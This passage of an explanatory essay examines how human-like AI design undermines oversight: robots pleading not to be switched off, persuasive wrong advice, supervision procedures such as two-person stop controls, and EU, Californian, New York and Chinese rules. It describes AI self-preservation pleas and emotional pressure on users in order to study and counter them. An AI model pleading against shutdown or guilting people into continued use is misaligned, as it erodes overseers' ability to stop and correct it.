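Since a machine's words seem to affect people more than its looks, removing its pleas to stay on should help people intervene more than removing its face. A system could still mention the practical consequences of a shutdown, such as losing unsaved files, without claiming to be afraid.

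Horstmann's experiment in effect tested a ban on pleas, and nearly everyone tried to switch off the Nao robot that didn't plead. Users would also lose very little under such a ban. It would mainly cost companies that profit from longer conversations, though the wellbeing app Flourish shows that a companion app can do without pleas.

A harder objection to a rule against pleas is that a machine's plea might one day be sincere. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has proposed that AI systems should prompt emotional reactions that fit their actual capacities and moral standing, so a machine that can't feel fear shouldn't claim to. Freire and colleagues point out that this policy works only if someone can tell what a system's moral standing is. They think it most defensible to assume that existing machines aren't conscious, because there is no independent evidence that they are. If that changed,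 a rule against pleas could hide something people ought to know. Developers could reduce this risk by recording pleas for specialists to examine, without showing them to the person who can switch the machine off.

Designers could also easily make a shutdown look routine, as with the robot arm that folded up, but nobody has tested whether this makes people quicker to switch a machine off. A slow shutdown would be dangerous in an emergency, so the machine would also need a separate control that stops it immediately.

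Designers can also make the face or voice less human, for instance by using a simple drawing or a voice that doesn't fully reproduce human intonation. The robot experiments give little reason to expect a large benefit, though the effect might be different for realistic moving faces.

Small changes of wording may not achieve much either. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment in which a system that called itself "I" seemed no more human overall than one that called itself "the system". In another experiment, empathetic language made a chatbot seem more human-like even though it was openly a chatbot. A company that replaced a realistic face with a cartoon but kept the emotional language might therefore do little to make its system seem less human.

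### What human-like design is good for

For people who can't type or can't easily read a screen, spoken conversation may be the only practical way to use an assistant. Human-like features can also make a system easier and more comfortable to use. According to Freire and colleagues, some users of AI companions report social support and short-term relief from loneliness.

A body can help too, as it did with the robot tutor in the puzzle experiment. Andriella and colleagues also cite healthcare research in which people followed instructions from a robot, trusted it and engaged with it more than they did with a tablet. This is useful if it gets someone to do their exercises or take the right medicine.

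These benefits and the risks to oversight can have the same cause. For example, a patient who follows a robot's good instructions more readily may also follow its bad ones.

Designers can provide some of the benefits without the risks. Someone who can't type needs the assistant to speak, but doesn't need it to sigh or sound hurt. Freire and colleagues cite a recommendation to combine a few human-like touches, such as a friendly tone or a simple avatar, with a clear statement that the system is artificial. The recommendation concerns how people experience a service, so it isn't evidence that this design helps them catch more errors.

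Making a machine less human-like can also do harm if people then trust it too little. Suppose an assistant gets 95 out of 100 cases right, while its user, working alone, gets 80 right. If the user always follows the assistant, they make 5 errors. If a colder design leads them to ignore its advice in 40% of cases, whether or not the advice is right, the expected number of errors is

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11

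The user now makes more than twice as many errors, even though they look more independent. The danger is greatest when the machine is better at the task than its user, the user can't easily check its answers, and delay is harmful, as with a guide robot that knows the way out of a burning building.

After early mistakes, people may give up sooner on a plain adviser than on a human-like one, even if the plain one is otherwise reliable. Making an adviser less human-like improves oversight only if people reject more wrong advice without rejecting too much good advice, so a fair test has to include both kinds of advice.

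### Procedures for the people in charge

An organisation can also change how people supervise a machine, for example by having them record their own judgement before they see its advice. They will then have thought about the case and can compare the advice with their own judgement.

In the drone experiment and the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, people made their own judgement before seeing the advice, and many still abandoned correct answers. Judging first therefore wasn't enough by itself. It may have helped somewhat, but neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first.

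At 30 seconds a case, the step would also add 100 minutes to the day of someone who reviews 200 cases, and they might start entering careless guesses. But the organisation would get a record of every case in which the machine changed someone's mind, and could find out how often the person's first judgement was right.

Another possibility is to require people to check the machine's answers against an independent source. In the experiments on warm and chatty chatbots, checking was optional and many people didn't do it. Neither study tested compulsory checking, and the better results of people who did check don't show how well it would work, because those people may have been more sceptical to begin with.

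Reviewers could also read a log of what the system did instead of discussing it with the system. The system then couldn't plead with them, look hurt or answer their objections with new arguments. But a log can contain the system's long, persuasive explanations, so reviewers should see the original documents and the system's actions before they read its reasons. The experiments didn't compare reviewers who read logs with reviewers who questioned the system. Reading a log after the system has acted is also too late to stop an action that can't be undone.

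Formally ranking the person above the machine is simple, but in the one experiment that tested it, this affected how quickly people decided more than what they decided.

An organisation could also give a second person control over stopping the machine. How much this helps depends on whether one person can act alone. Suppose that each person has a 30% chance of leaving a pleading machine on, about the rate in the Nao experiments, and that the two decide independently:

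| Who can stop the machine | Chance that it stays on |
| --- | --- |
| One person | 30% |
| Either of two people | 0.3² = 9% |
| Two people, who must agree | 1 − 0.7² = 51% |

Requiring people to agree before they can stop a machine makes it even harder to intervene. Two people should have to agree before a machine takes a risky action, but either should be able to stop it alone.

People in the drone experiment caught about 47% of the robot's wrong objections. Two independent reviewers would catch 1 − 0.53², or about 72%, if either could reject an objection alone. The gain would be smaller if both reviewers tended to find the same bad advice convincing, and zero if they always made the same mistakes.

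One proposal is to let a second person, who has never talked to the machine, switch it off. That person is more likely to judge independently and has less reason to be polite to the machine or feel attached to it. However, this requires extra staff, and each person may leave the decision to the other. None of the experiments on switching off a robot tested this arrangement.

### What the EU AI Act requires

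Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems only, including some that authorities use in education, asylum or criminal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, and halt it with a stop button or similar control. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

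Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union changed the law so that Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

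The same amendment removed machinery, a category that matters for robots, from the AI Act's direct scope for most purposes. Machinery law is to include corresponding requirements "in due course".

Article 14 may do little about automation bias, even once it applies. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it only requires the company providing the system to make awareness of the bias possible. A person can know about the bias and still follow wrong advice. The bias also arises in the organisation that uses the system, and depends partly on how that organisation works. A different article does require that organisation to choose competent overseers.

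Enforcement will be difficult as well. To prove that someone was biased, an authority would often need to know what an unbiased person would have decided, and in many cases that is unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards accompanying the Act should refer to the latest research on automation bias.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act provides for a stop button, but the only psychological bias the Act names is automation bias, so it doesn't address the pity or politeness that might keep someone from pressing the button. The article also includes a version of the two-person check. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces at a distance, before anyone acts on it. Member states can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

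Article 50, by contrast, has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots, avatars, AI companions and robotic pets among the systems covered. The guidelines aren't binding, but companies that break the rule itself risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. (For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure is the limit.)

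In most cases, one prominent notice before the first interaction is likely to be enough. The European Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier situations, including health and financial advice, complaints handling, and companions that people may become attached to. A voice assistant must identify itself in words, because a special tone alone isn't enough. The system must also say what it is if someone asks.

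Companies can leave out the notice only when there is almost no doubt that the system is an AI. A robot's visible mechanical parts make this exception easier to claim, while a human-sounding voice or a picture of a person makes it harder. A realistic avatar in virtual reality needs a notice, but a coding assistant available only to professional developers may not need one. Article 50 doesn't cover traditional industrial robots that work in a closed setting without interacting with people.

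One stated purpose of the notice is to prevent overreliance. The experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gives reason to doubt that it will do so in text chats, where nearly everyone already knows they are talking to an AI. A notice could matter much more on a video call, because about half of the people in Tavus's test took its avatar for a human. Such people would at least learn from the notice that there was an AI to supervise.

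Article 50 doesn't limit how human-like a system may be or require the notice to disclose what the system is trying to achieve. A robot that announced it was an AI and then begged people not to switch it off wouldn't breach this article. Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can complain to the authorities. But a wrong answer isn't in itself a breach of Article 50, so users still need a way to report ordinary mistakes to the operator.

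### Companion chatbots in the US and China

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) became law on 13 October 2025. According to *SB 243*, by Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd, it took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over many conversations.

Operators must tell users that a companion is artificial if they could otherwise mistake it for a person. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the companion is artificial, and must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours during continuing use. Operators also need a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm.

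New York has a similar rule that isn't limited to minors. As Freire and colleagues describe it, companion apps must tell users at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, that they aren't communicating with a human, and must repeat this every three hours during continuing use. Someone could chat for two hours every evening without ever seeing the three-hour reminder.

*Regulating AI “Companion Chatbots”* explains that the Californian law excludes chatbots that companies use only for customer service, business operations, productivity or technical support. The law would therefore not normally cover an assistant that pays invoices, even one with a realistic face. The notices also tell people what a chatbot is, but they don't stop the chatbot from making people feel guilty for leaving.

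China's July 2026 policy targets attachment more directly. According to Sixth Tone, it bans AI services that lead to emotional dependence. The ban could reduce the number of people who would fight to keep a harmful system running. It would be less help to the bookkeeper with the wrong invoice, who could approve the payment without feeling anything for the assistant.
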